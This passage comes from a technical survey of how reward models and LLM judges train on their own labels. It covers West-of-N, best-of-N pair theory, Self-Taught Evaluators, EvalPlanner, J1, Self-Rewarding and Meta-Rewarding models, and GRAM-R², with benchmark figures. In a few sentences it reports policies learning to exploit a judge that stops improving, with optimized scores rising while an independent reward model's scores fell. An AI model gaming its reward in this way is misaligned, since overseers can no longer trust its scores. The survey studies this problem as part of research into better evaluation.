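The gap can also be negative, so that DPO's implicit score is higher for the response labelled as worse. The method selects these pairs first because it ranks gaps by their signed value. Some of them may correct a real mistake by the selecting model, while others are probably labelling errors.

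A test of different cutoffs on SHP suggests that the errors matter. Keeping 5% of the pairs gave an overall score of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for 10% and 71.1% for 15%. A shortage of data doesn't easily explain the low score, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and the selection from UltraFeedback scored 73.3% with about 6,000.

None of this supports keeping pairs with narrow gaps in West-of-N. A close pair is valuable when its label contains information that the scorer lacks, but in West-of-N the scorer also assigns the label. The gap is therefore never negative, and the smallest gaps belong to pairs the model can barely tell apart. Those pairs probably made ordinary self-training fail.

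### What best-of-N pairs teach when the labels are right

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse what a reward model learns from such pairs if every label is correct. They assume that each response has a true reward and that an oracle, which is not the model in training, picks the best and the worst. In their simplified version, the worst response comes from a separate sample of N. With unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry model then learns

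r(A) = log(P_best(A) / P_worst(A)) + constant

where P_best(A) is the probability that the best of N samples is A, and P_worst(A) is the probability that the worst is A. If no single response is very likely, this is approximately

r(A) = (N − 1) × log(F / (1 − F)) + constant

where F is the share of the policy's responses to that prompt that are worse than A.

This reward puts all responses in the right order, but it depends only on their rank. If one response is better than 90% of the policy's output and another is better than 50%, their learned scores differ by 2.2 when N = 2 and by 138 when N = 64, however large or small the real difference is. The responses about Canberra would end up as far apart as those about the wine stain, which is another argument for the confidence filter.

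In practice, the best and worst responses come from the same sample. With a perfect oracle, the label then always agrees with the true order. Widening a gap between scores therefore always reduces the loss, and no finite set of scores minimizes it. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the model's scores are bounded, the result still approaches the simplified version as N grows. The difference shrinks exponentially with N for best-versus-worst pairs, and at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) for best-versus-random pairs.

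The choice of N then involves a trade-off. A larger N widens the gaps between learned scores, so the model can make larger errors in estimating them and still get the order right. But it also makes the training pairs less varied. Pukdee and colleagues measure variety by connectivity, which considers every two reward functions f and g that the model could learn and takes the lowest possible value of

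(mean squared difference between f's and g's gaps on the training pairs) / (the same on the test pairs)

If connectivity is close to zero, two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs and still disagree on the test. As N grows, the best-versus-worst pairs for each prompt converge on a single comparison between the best and worst possible responses. Mid-quality responses drop out of the training data, which then no longer determines their order.

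The researchers' measurements show connectivity falling as N rises, but their proofs only partly establish this decline. They prove that connectivity falls no faster than exponentially in N, but their upper bounds on it level off, and the bound for best-versus-worst pairs never drops below a constant.

A lower bound on accuracy combines the two effects for a simplified version of best-versus-random pairs. The bound doesn't yield a best value of N. It requires a model that can represent the full range of learned scores. That range grows with N, and one factor in the bound's error term grows exponentially with the range.

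### Testing the trade-off

In a synthetic test with 16 possible responses, a larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few training pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did as well or better, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10%.

The results on real text were less clear. Pukdee and colleagues sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained a linear layer on a frozen copy of the same model, with N from 2 to 16. A larger N again helped when there were few pairs, and best-versus-worst pairs beat best-versus-random pairs. With more pairs, these differences disappeared, but N = 2 never outperformed the larger values. The researchers suggest that variety may matter less on this test because its comparisons don't cover all possible responses evenly.

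An outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, picked the responses for the training pairs and also determined the right answers on the test, so by definition no label was wrong. The experiment therefore leaves out the main benefit of a large N in self-training, which is more accurate labels.

Based on their results, the researchers recommend a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N with more pairs when labels are cheap, for instance when a language model provides them. Labels in West-of-N cost almost nothing, so this rule would favor a small N. But Pace and colleagues found that self-training with N = 2 made the reward model worse. The rule fails here because it works only if the cheap labels are also correct.

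The advice for scarce labels depends on how people choose the best response. In the test on real text, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Finding the best of N responses by tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16. Pukdee and colleagues estimate at most log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. Finding the best responses for the 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 comparisons, against 8,192 for N = 2. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick out the best response at a glance, as they might with images.

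The reward model learns a larger gap between two responses when a larger share of the policy's output falls between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend sampling more responses that fall between those the reward model will have to tell apart. For safety, these would be answers that are better than harmful ones but worse than acceptable ones.

The researchers tested this with 512 best-versus-random pairs per task and N = 4. On a safety data set, sampling more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while sampling more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. On grade-school mathematics, sampling fewer responses with middling scores helped. The researchers reconciled this with the theory by noting that the model's responses already scored high, so even a middling score was above that of a typical wrong answer in the test. This explanation is reasonable, but a practitioner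 would need to know the scores in advance to use the rule.

### The rejected response in policy training

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested how the choice of pair affects a policy trained with DPO. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had a fixed outside reward model score the responses. As they increased N from 5 to 200, the policies trained on best-versus-worst pairs did not consistently improve, and the one based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse.

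They then selected seven of 200 responses to each prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. These form 21 possible pairs. The researchers trained a separate policy on each kind of pair for each of the four models, 84 policies in all, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison with 805 questions.

In most cases, the best pair consisted of the responses two standard deviations above and below the mean. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pair gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than best-versus-worst pairs. Pairs with a narrow gap did much worse. Pairing the responses two and one standard deviations above the mean gave 34.6%.

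Xiao and colleagues tracked training loss for six kinds of pair, all with the best response as the preferred one. Best-versus-worst pairs had the lowest loss, and they suspect overfitting. To address this, they prefer the best of all N responses but reject the worst of only five. With N = 400, this gave 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the best and worst of all 400. They describe the worst of five as a good substitute for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, however, it is only 1.2 standard deviations below on average, so the exact position seems to matter less than avoiding the extreme.

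The result applies only partly to reward models. DPO and Bradley-Terry reward models use the same form of loss, so very easy pairs could produce a low loss and little learning in both. But a policy gains little from learning to avoid a response it would almost never write. A reward model may need to recognize such a response, because reinforcement learning can lead the policy to produce text it rarely wrote before.

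The two sets of experiments also overlap less than you would expect from their values of N. If scores are normally distributed, the worst of 64 responses averages 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 200 averages 2.7 below. At their largest N, Pace and colleagues therefore selected responses close to the ones that worked best for Xiao and colleagues.

### Choosing N and the pair

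For a reward model that learns from its own labels, the best supported choice is the best-versus-worst pair with N well above 2. Direct evidence only goes up to N = 64, and it isn't clear that N = 64 is worth the extra samples. In the model with normal noise, raising N from 8 to 64 improves label accuracy from 92% to 99% but takes eight times as many samples. If prompts are plentiful, the same samples could provide eight times as many pairs at N = 8. The sweep by Pace and colleagues doesn't show which is better, because it used the same prompts for every N.

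The right N also depends on the scorer. A weak scorer whose errors stay moderate in size needs a larger N to produce reliable labels, but one that occasionally makes huge errors is safer with a smaller N. A developer could check this by having people or a separate judge label a few hundred pairs at several values of N, and stop increasing N once their agreement with the scorer stops rising.

Best-versus-worst pairs should supplement other comparisons, not replace them. In West-of-N, the labelled comparisons in the training mix supply pairs that are closer in quality. Shen and colleagues' reward models did worse on summaries when trained on best-versus-worst pairs alone, and the loss of variety that Pukdee and colleagues describe could be one reason.

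If people or a stronger judge can label some of the pairs, they should label those with close scores, since the scorer can already label pairs with wide gaps reasonably well. This matters most for a reward model that will choose among many good responses, while one that mainly has to detect bad responses can rely more on pairs with wide gaps. For training a policy with DPO, the evidence favours pairing a very good preferred response with a clearly worse rejected one that is not the worst of a large sample.

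## How does a judge train itself on pairs built to have a known answer?

Researchers can construct two responses so that they know in advance which is better, rather than letting a scorer label its own pairs. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) at Meta paired a response to the prompt with a response to a subtly altered version of it, so the first should be better. The judge writes out its reasoning about the pair, and the researchers keep that reasoning only if it ends in the known answer. Unlike the teacher in West-of-N, the judge never picks the best and worst of several responses.

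### The procedure

The researchers started with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, as the seed. A second model, Mixtral, prepared the data. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Mixtral sorts real user requests from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, into categories. The researchers keep the 20,582 that it classes as reasoning.
2. Mixtral answers each prompt as usual. This is the better response.
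3. Mixtral writes a modified prompt that is "highly relevant but not semantically identical" to the original, then answers the modified prompt as well as it can. This is the worse response.
4. The current judge sees the original prompt and both responses, in random order, and writes 15 judgments. Each contains some reasoning and a verdict.
5. The researchers discard judgments with the wrong verdict and keep one of the others at random. If all 15 are wrong, they drop the pair.
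6. They fine-tune the seed model on the kept judgments to get the next judge, then return to step 4.

Step 5 is called rejection sampling. Mixtral also wrote the judgments in the first round, and the Llama judge wrote them from the second round on. Every round restarts from the original Llama model, so a judge influences its successor only through the training data.

For the prompt about getting red wine out of a cotton shirt, Mixtral might change the shirt to a wool carpet. Its second response would then give sound advice about dabbing and drying a carpet, which would be little help with a shirt. Suppose nine of the 15 judgments favor the shirt answer and six favor the carpet answer because it is more detailed. The researchers would keep one of the nine, and training on it would make that kind of reasoning more likely.

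The judge never sees the altered prompt, so the label contains information the judge lacks. This is the main advantage over self-assigned labels. Even if the judge usually prefers the carpet answer, the label marks the other answer as better, and training on it can change the judge's verdict.

This requires at least one correct judgment out of 15. If each judgment reaches the known answer with probability p, the chance of keeping the pair is

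1 − (1 − p)^15

Rejection sampling discards judgments that contradict the label and keeps a pair if at least one judgment agrees with it. With 15 samples per pair, the chance of keeping a pair is 79% if each judgment has a 10% chance of agreeing, and over 99.9% if each has a 50% chance. Difficult pairs therefore usually stay in the training data, but so do mislabelled ones. If the label is wrong and the judge correctly disagrees with it nine times out of ten, the pair still has a 79% chance of staying, and the kept judgment will be one of the judge's mistakes.

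### Results over five rounds

The table shows scores in percent. The first five columns are from RewardBench. The MT-Bench column shows how often the judge agrees with people's choices between two answers to the same question, excluding ties. The last column is accuracy on held-out examples from HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings.

| | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2 |
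|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 65.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 68.4 |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 69.5 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 78.9 | 70.8 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 71.4 |
| Round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 71.0 |

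Sampling 32 judgments per pair and taking the most common verdict gave a RewardBench score of 88.7. At the time, GPT-4 scored 84.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 88.1.

The overall gain is 12.3 points, not the 12.9 that the scores suggest. The seed's 75.4 matches the figure that Lambert and colleagues report, which includes the benchmark's half-weighted fifth section, while the trained judges' scores average only the four main sections. Averaged over those four, the seed scores about 76.

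Some of the first round's gain may also have come from Mixtral. One round gave 81.4 instead of 83.9 when Llama wrote both the responses and the judgments, and 80.0 when Llama judged Mixtral's responses.

Wang and colleagues compared their constructed labels with human ones by training the same seed model on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 annotations. After one round, human labels gave a score of 85.6, 1.7 points more than constructed labels did. After four rounds, constructed labels were ahead, 87.7 to 87.0, and they reached 88.3 after a fifth. The two kinds of label therefore worked about equally well. Mixing them gave scores between 83.3 and 85.8 depending on the proportions, with no clear trend. An ordinary reward model that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2, also from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scored 88.8.

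The final judge was still biased toward the response shown second. Its RewardBench accuracy was 91.1% when the better response was always second and 85.5% when it was always first, even though the training data contained equal numbers of verdicts for each position.

### Why do the benchmarks disagree?

Nearly all of the RewardBench gain came from two of its four sections. Chat Hard rose by 25 points and Safety by 22, while Reasoning rose by 2.5 and Chat fell by 1.

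Chat Hard closely resembles the training data. About half of its pairs (226 of 456) come from parts of LLMBar, a test set from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) that was built in much the same way. In these pairs, the worse response answers a similar but different prompt and often reads better than the correct one. The large gain on Chat Hard shows that the judge learned to notice when a response answers the wrong prompt, but it isn't strong evidence of better judgment in general.

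The Reasoning pairs set a correct solution against a faulty one to the same problem, which the training pairs rarely do, because their worse response is a genuine attempt at a different problem. Training on HelpSteer2, which has human ratings of correctness, raised the Reasoning score to 86.7 in one round. Training on the constructed pairs raised it to 83.9 at most, in round three, and it had fallen to 81.0 by round five. If the two tests are treated as independent, that fall has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so it may be partly chance.

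The subject of the prompts can't be the main cause of the Safety gain. The researchers selected prompts about reasoning, but in a separate test, pairs built from coding prompts raised Safety just as much, from 69.2 to 85.3. The source of the judgments may matter more, because Safety reached only 72.8 when Llama judged Mixtral's responses.

On MT-Bench, both answers usually address the question and people choose the one they like better, so training on off-target answers helps less. Average agreement with people's choices barely changed. It rose from 73.8% to 81.8% on coding questions, but fell from 70.0% to 68.5% on writing and from 78.8% to 75.2% on role-play. This is consistent with the judge getting better at checking answers but not at judging style. The results for individual categories are noisy, though. Agreement on mathematics fell to 73.3% in round four, then rose to 82.5% in round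 five. There may also have been little room to improve, since GPT-4 agreed with people only 79.1% of the time.

Accuracy rose by 5.5 points on HelpSteer2, while agreement on MT-Bench hardly changed. One possible reason is that HelpSteer2's labels come from separate ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which is closer to what the judge practises than choosing directly between two answers. Another is that the seed model started lower on HelpSteer2.

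### When is the "worse" response not worse?

The construction fails if the altered prompt is so similar to the original that one answer suits both. This seems to have happened in the training example that Wang and colleagues print. A user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". One response says the percentage difference is about 35%, and the other says the percentage increase from 12,000 to 16,200 is about 35%. Both use the same formula and working.

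In the example, the judge gives both responses full marks for accuracy, relevance and clarity, then picks the first because "percentage difference" is the more specific term. That term often means the gap divided by the average of the two numbers, which would be 30%, so the second response's wording is arguably better. Fine-tuning on this judgment would teach the judge to justify a preference between responses that don't really differ in quality.

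Zeng and colleagues anticipated that an answer to a similar prompt may also be correct for the original, so they checked every pair by hand and changed or removed the doubtful ones. Expert annotators then agreed with one another 94% of the time. ChatGPT almost always failed when the researchers asked it to write the altered prompts. GPT-4 did better, but it tended to make the same kind of change each time, replacing a phrase with a related one.

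Self-Taught Evaluators has no such manual check, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often the labels are right. Mixtral may have written better altered prompts than ChatGPT did, but the printed example suggests at least some were too close to the original.

Wang and colleagues also tried asking a model for a bad answer to the original prompt. One round of training on these pairs gave a RewardBench score of 80.7, compared with 83.8 for altered prompts. The reason may be one that Zeng and colleagues ran into when they asked GPT-4 for answers that looked good but were unhelpful or wrong. Most were either correct, which makes the label wrong, or obviously wrong, which makes the pair too easy. An answer to an altered prompt is harder to dismiss because the model was asked for a good response.

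Even with perfect labels, altered prompts can produce only some kinds of quality difference. The worse response can miss a requirement, such as a word limit or the material of a garment. But several other differences fall outside the method:

- **Right and wrong attempts at the same problem.** Nothing checks the better response. If Mixtral solves a problem incorrectly, its solution still counts as better than a correct solution to a different problem.
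- **Two good answers that differ in depth, tone or taste.** Both responses are the model's best effort, so neither is deliberately duller or less thoughtful.
- **Harmful answers and proper refusals.** The altered prompt changes the subject of the request, so any contrast between a harmful answer and a refusal would be accidental.
- **Answers better than the generating model can write.** The judge never practises on them.

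Later researchers have added other kinds of constructed pair, which fill some of these gaps.

### Judges for images

In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They started with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and 100,000 prompts about images. This model wrote all the responses and judgments, without a second model like Mixtral.

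The pairs are built in two ways, depending on the task. For open-ended tasks such as captions, the model describes the image, then rewrites a description with one or two details changed, such as turning a red bus blue, while keeping the length and style the same. The unchanged version counts as better. For questions with short answers, the model answers 16 times. If at least five answers agree, the most common answer counts as better than a different one drawn at random.

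The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the researchers keep its reasoning only if both verdicts match the label. They kept 19% of the data in the first round and 43% by the fourth. This filter is stricter than keeping one correct judgment out of 15, and it removes many verdicts that depend on the order of the responses.

These are the results over four rounds, on two benchmarks for vision-language judges, in percent:

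| | Seed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 38.3 | 45.2 | 52.1 | 48.8 | 53.8 |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 49.9 | 51.9 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 53.9 |

The judge's final VL-RewardBench score (51% in the paper's abstract) is about the same as that of a 90-billion-parameter Llama model. The larger model scored higher on Multimodal RewardBench, with 61.8%.

The gains again reflect how the pairs were built. Accuracy at detecting invented details, which resemble the altered captions, rose from 30% to 51%, and accuracy on questions about images rose from 57% to 69%. Accuracy on safety barely changed (31.7% to 32.9%), and Lin and colleagues point out that their method never generated toxic or biased responses for the judge to train on.

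The majority answers, unlike the altered captions, are ordinary pseudo-labels, so if the model makes the same mistake in most of its 16 answers, that mistake becomes the preferred response.

Lin and colleagues also tested using the answers supplied with the data instead of majority answers. Surprisingly, the judge did better with majority answers, by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning section and 9.5% on Multimodal RewardBench's questions about images. One reason is that the judge agreed with the majority labels more often, so more pairs passed the filter. Cutting the majority data to the same size as the other set reduced the advantage but didn't eliminate it. The result shows only that majority labels gave this judge more usable training data, not that they are more accurate.

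A correct verdict can also come with poor reasoning. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, two responses transcribe a number from an image, and one gets it wrong. The judge picks the correct response because that response describes the font and colour, but never mentions the other response's error. The filter keeps this judgment. In a blind review of 20 examples, reasoning from later rounds was better in 55% and reasoning from earlier rounds in 10%, so it probably improved overall.

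### Adding mathematics and learning from wrong verdicts

Meta's next text judges also trained on pairs in which one response is demonstrably wrong. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, reused about 17,600 altered-prompt pairs from Self-Taught Evaluators and built about 4,100 new pairs from mathematics problems. Mixtral attempted each problem several times, and the researchers paired a solution that reached the correct final answer with one that didn't. The correct answers came with the problems, so this part relies on outside information.

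The EvalPlanner judge first writes a plan for assessing responses to the prompt without seeing them, then follows the plan to reach a verdict. For each pair of responses, the researchers sampled five plans and eight judgments per plan, four with the responses in each order. After an initial round of fine-tuning on correct judgments, they used DPO to train the judge to prefer judgments with the right verdict over those with the wrong one. DPO therefore also learns from the wrong judgments, which rejection sampling discards.

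In a test with 2,500 mathematics prompts, the seed model scored 84.0 on RewardBench. Training it to give verdicts without reasoning raised its score to 86.2, while fine-tuning it on correct judgments raised it to 86.8. Adding DPO, which contrasts good judgments with bad ones, brought the score to 90.5 and accounted for most of the gain. With all the data, EvalPlanner scored 92.5 after one round of DPO and 93.9 with two rounds.

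Saha and colleagues also trained a judge on each kind of pair separately. The mathematics pairs gave a higher Reasoning score (93.4 against 89.3), and the altered-prompt pairs gave a higher Chat Hard score (82.9 against 79.8). This supports the idea that a judge improves mainly at the distinctions in its training pairs.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on the same pairs with reinforcement learning. For each pair, the judge writes five judgments and gets a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. The training algorithm makes judgments with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, so a pair provides no signal if all five verdicts agree. Unlike in the earlier methods, the judgments always come from the latest version of the judge.

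Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version, which scores each response from 0 to 10 and is rewarded when the better response gets the higher score. The 70-billion-parameter model ordered 65.0% of pairs correctly on a test of right and wrong answers, while the pairwise version chose correctly in both presentation orders on 61.2%. On pairs labeled by human votes, the pointwise model's single scores were no better than guessing (50.6%), partly because of ties. Averaging 32 scores per response raised this to 65.1%.

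The table compares EvalPlanner and the pairwise J1, both trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. PPE is the test set from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a verdict counts only if it is correct in both orders of the two responses.

| Benchmark | What the pairs contain | Seed | EvalPlanner | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mixed, as described earlier | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
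| PPE Correctness | Right and wrong answers | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| JudgeBench | Right and wrong answers to hard questions | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| RM-Bench | Subtle errors, with varied style | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| FollowBenchEval | Responses that meet or miss constraints | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| PPE Preference | Human votes between two responses | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |

Whitehouse and colleagues used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to keep, so its score there may be slightly inflated. The gains on the other tests of correctness and constraints are good evidence that constructed pairs can improve a judge, and they exceed what altered prompts alone achieved. On JudgeBench, a version of the Self-Taught Evaluator scored 48.3, slightly below the 50.3 that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored without further training. But adding mathematics pairs didn't help every seed model, since the EvalPlanner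 trained from Llama-3.1 scored only 50.9. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, so differences of two or three points are unreliable.

On PPE Preference, the 70-billion-parameter judges' agreement with human votes hardly changed, as on MT-Bench. The benchmark has about 10,200 pairs, so a large gain would have been visible. Noise in the votes may leave little room for improvement, since even DeepSeek-R1, which is nearly ten times as large, scored only 68.0. An 8-billion-parameter version of J1 improved from 56.4 to 60.3, which suggests that constructed pairs can bring a weak judge closer to human preferences. The pairs helped the larger judges detect errors and missed instructions, but not choose between answers that people might reasonably disagree about.

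## What happens when the loop runs for several rounds?

A reward model that has trained on its own labels can label new pairs and train again, so its mistakes in one round can change the labels in the next. Self-Taught Evaluators also runs for several rounds, but its judge's mistakes don't change later labels because those depend on how the researchers built the pairs.

### Repeating West-of-N

Pace and colleagues ran West-of-N for several rounds on the Reddit summaries. After reinforcement learning, the updated policy generated new responses, the latest reward model picked the best and worst of them, and the next reward model trained on those pairs. Human comparisons still made up half the training data in every round.

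Accuracy on held-out human comparisons rose in the first round and fell partway back in later rounds, but the best-of-64 win rate kept rising, by an amount that Pace and colleagues call significant.

They explain this as specialization. Each round trains the reward model on the current policy's responses, so it could get better at ranking the responses it will score and worse at ranking the other models' summaries in the human comparisons.

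The results are also consistent with the reward model reinforcing its own errors from round to round. Suppose the first model slightly overrates summaries that include extra detail. It labels the next round's pairs accordingly, and the next model learns the same bias from more examples. Accuracy then falls because the reward model is getting worse at predicting what people prefer. The win rate can still rise if the rater has the same bias, which is a real possibility for the T5 rater because it learned from the same pool of annotators.

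Both explanations become more complicated if Pace and colleagues kept their usual best-of-64 test, which samples from the policy before reinforcement learning. The later reward models would then have trained on responses from a different policy than the one used in the test. Specialization could still help, because reinforcement learning teaches the policy to write more often what it previously wrote only at its best, and a best-of-64 test requires the reward model to tell such responses apart.

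The type of teacher may also matter. In the first round, a pairwise teacher labelled pairs for a pointwise student. If that student then became the teacher, as the description suggests, later students no longer learned from a more accurate type of model. This could explain why accuracy stopped rising, but not why it fell.

New human comparisons of the latest policy's responses would show whether the reward model is specializing or drifting towards its own preferences. Its accuracy on these comparisons should rise with each round if it is specializing, and stay flat or fall, as it did on the old comparisons, if it is drifting. With 2,000 comparisons, each accuracy would have a standard error of about one point. It would be cheaper to show people only the pairs that the first-round and last-round reward models rank differently, since the other pairs can't show which model is better.

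As a second test, the researchers could repeat the rounds using only responses from the original policy, which would require no new human labels. The reward model would then have no new kind of response to adapt to, so a continued fall in accuracy would point to drift. Pace and colleagues don't report either test.

### One model that writes, scores and learns

West-of-N keeps the policy and the reward model separate, while *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses one model for both. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. In each judging example, the model reads a response, writes a short justification and gives a score out of five. An earlier version of the model wrote these judgments, and the researchers kept the ones whose scores put the responses in the same order as human rankings.

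The fine-tuned model, M1, then produced its own training data:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. M1 writes four responses to each prompt.
3. M1 scores every response three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest-scored and lowest-scored responses become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
5. DPO on these pairs turns M1 into M2.

M2 went through the same steps to produce M3, so the model trained on its own labels twice, first on 3,964 pairs and then on 6,942.

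GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 256 test prompts. M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of them and lost on 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% for M1 to 15.4% for M2 and 20.4% for M3. The models did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

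The preference pairs contain responses but no judgments, so any change in the model's judging is a side effect of training the policy. Yuan and colleagues expected some transfer because judging is an instruction-following task, and they report that the model's agreement with human rankings improved. But the DPO loss does not penalize the model for becoming a worse judge.

The test of judging was also small, with 541 examples and an average of 2.85 ranked responses per prompt. If each example is one response, that makes about 190 prompts and 500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two points. A small improvement between rounds could be chance. The rankings came from the same data set as the judging examples, so the test doesn't show whether the model became a better judge of other people's preferences.

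### Training the judge on its own judgments

Meta-Rewarding, a later method from Wu and colleagues, trains the judge directly. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this addresses a weakness of self-rewarding models: if the judge doesn't improve along with the answers, its feedback stops helping and the policy learns to exploit it.

The same model takes on a third role, the meta-judge, which rates the model's own judgments. Suppose the model writes several judgments of its answer to the question about the wine stain. One gives the answer five points for its clear steps, and another gives it three for not mentioning bleach. As meta-judge, the model decides which judgment is better. The best and worst judgments form a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on these pairs as well as the usual pairs of responses. Wu and colleagues also added a safeguard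 against favouring long responses.

The model therefore labels both its answers and its judgments. EvalPlanner also uses DPO on pairs of judgments, but it prefers the judgment whose verdict matches a known answer, while Meta-Rewarding prefers the one the model itself rates more highly. If the model gives high ratings to judgments that merely sound thorough, it will train itself to write more of them. A gain in the policy's win rate would not rule this out, so the useful evidence is the judge's agreement with people, measured after every round.

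### When the policy is the reward model

DPO's implicit reward, β × log(π(A) / π₀(A)), can replace a separate judging step. It still works as a score after training because it measures how much more likely training has made response A.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, start with a policy that has already had one round of DPO on human or AI preference data. In each new round, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the researchers score them with

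r(A) = β × log(π_now(A) / π_before(A)) − α × length of A

where π_now is the current policy and π_before is the policy one round earlier. They keep the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses and run DPO again, using π_now as the new starting model.

The researchers use a length penalty because, in the first round, the responses preferred under the implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They choose α to bring the average difference as close to zero as possible, and it fell to −21 characters. They also mix in some of the original preference data in every round, because the implicit reward only approximates human preferences.

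On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate rose by 8.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 9.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. The implicit reward also worked better than prompting the policy to judge its own responses. These results measure the quality of the policy's answers, but they don't show whether the implicit reward agreed with people more often after each round.

It isn't obvious why a policy should learn anything from its own previous update. Suppose the labels were probabilities instead of winners and losers, the policy fitted them perfectly, and there were no length penalty and no original data in the mix. The new policy would then satisfy

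log(π_new(A) / π_now(A)) = log(π_now(A) / π_before(A)) + constant

so each round would repeat the last update. One extra round would have the same effect as running the original DPO with half the β, and two extra rounds the same effect as a third of it. The loop would let the policy move further from its starting point in pursuit of the same reward, without making the reward any more accurate.

The real procedure differs from this in that it uses both winners and losers, corrects for length and keeps the original data. Still, some of the gain could come simply from moving further from the starting model, and ordinary DPO with a smaller β would be a good control for that.

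Responses can also get longer when the scorer is a separate model. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) measures reward with a 34-billion-parameter model. It reports that without a length penalty, responses were about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round, and the length-corrected win rate was 12%, far below the uncorrected rate.

### Adding written reasons

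The more recent *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop bad labels from building up over the rounds by filtering the labels and attaching a written reason to each one. The researchers first train a separate model on 40,500 human-labelled comparisons with written feedback. Given a pair and its label, this model writes four explanations of why the preferred response is better. The researchers keep the one that depends most on the particular pair, which removes generic praise.

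The reward model first trains on a million labelled comparisons with these explanations added. Three rounds of self-training follow. In each round, the model labels new pairs built from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. It labels each pair several times and takes the majority vote. The researchers keep the 500,000 most confident labels, add explanations, and retrain the model on all the data so far. Finally, they fine-tune it on the human-written feedback.

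The table gives accuracy in percent and includes two ordinary reward models trained on the same million labelled comparisons. One outputs a score, and the other selects the better response.

| | RM-Bench, 8B | JudgeBench, 8B | RM-Bench, 3B | JudgeBench, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs a score | 76.0 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 73.4 |
| Names the better response | 79.2 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 76.6 |
| GRAM-R² | 85.7 | 81.0 | 83.8 | 80.3 |

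The difference can't be attributed to self-training alone, because GRAM-R² also learned from explanations of the labelled comparisons, which neither of the other models had, and from the final fine-tuning. The 3-billion-parameter version trained on labels from the 8-billion-parameter version instead of labelling its own data, so its gain comes from distillation.

When the researchers varied the amount of training data from zero to 2.5 million examples, accuracy rose most over the first 1.5 million. If the million labelled comparisons came first, those 1.5 million include only one round of self-labelled pairs, and the later rounds added less. He et al. saw a similar pattern with Gemma-2B, whose progress flattened after the second round of SSRM.

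The results after reinforcement learning are more encouraging. A policy trained with GRAM-R² had a length-corrected win rate of 13.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 10.2% and 7.4% for policies trained with the two ordinary reward models. During training with the ordinary models, a separate reward model's scores soon began to fall while the scores being optimized kept rising. With GRAM-R², the separate model's scores kept improving.

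However, the written reasons do not check the labels, because the explaining model receives each label first and generates an argument for it even when the label is wrong. Only the majority vote and the confidence filter protect against wrong labels, and a consistent mistake would pass both.

### Remembering earlier verdicts

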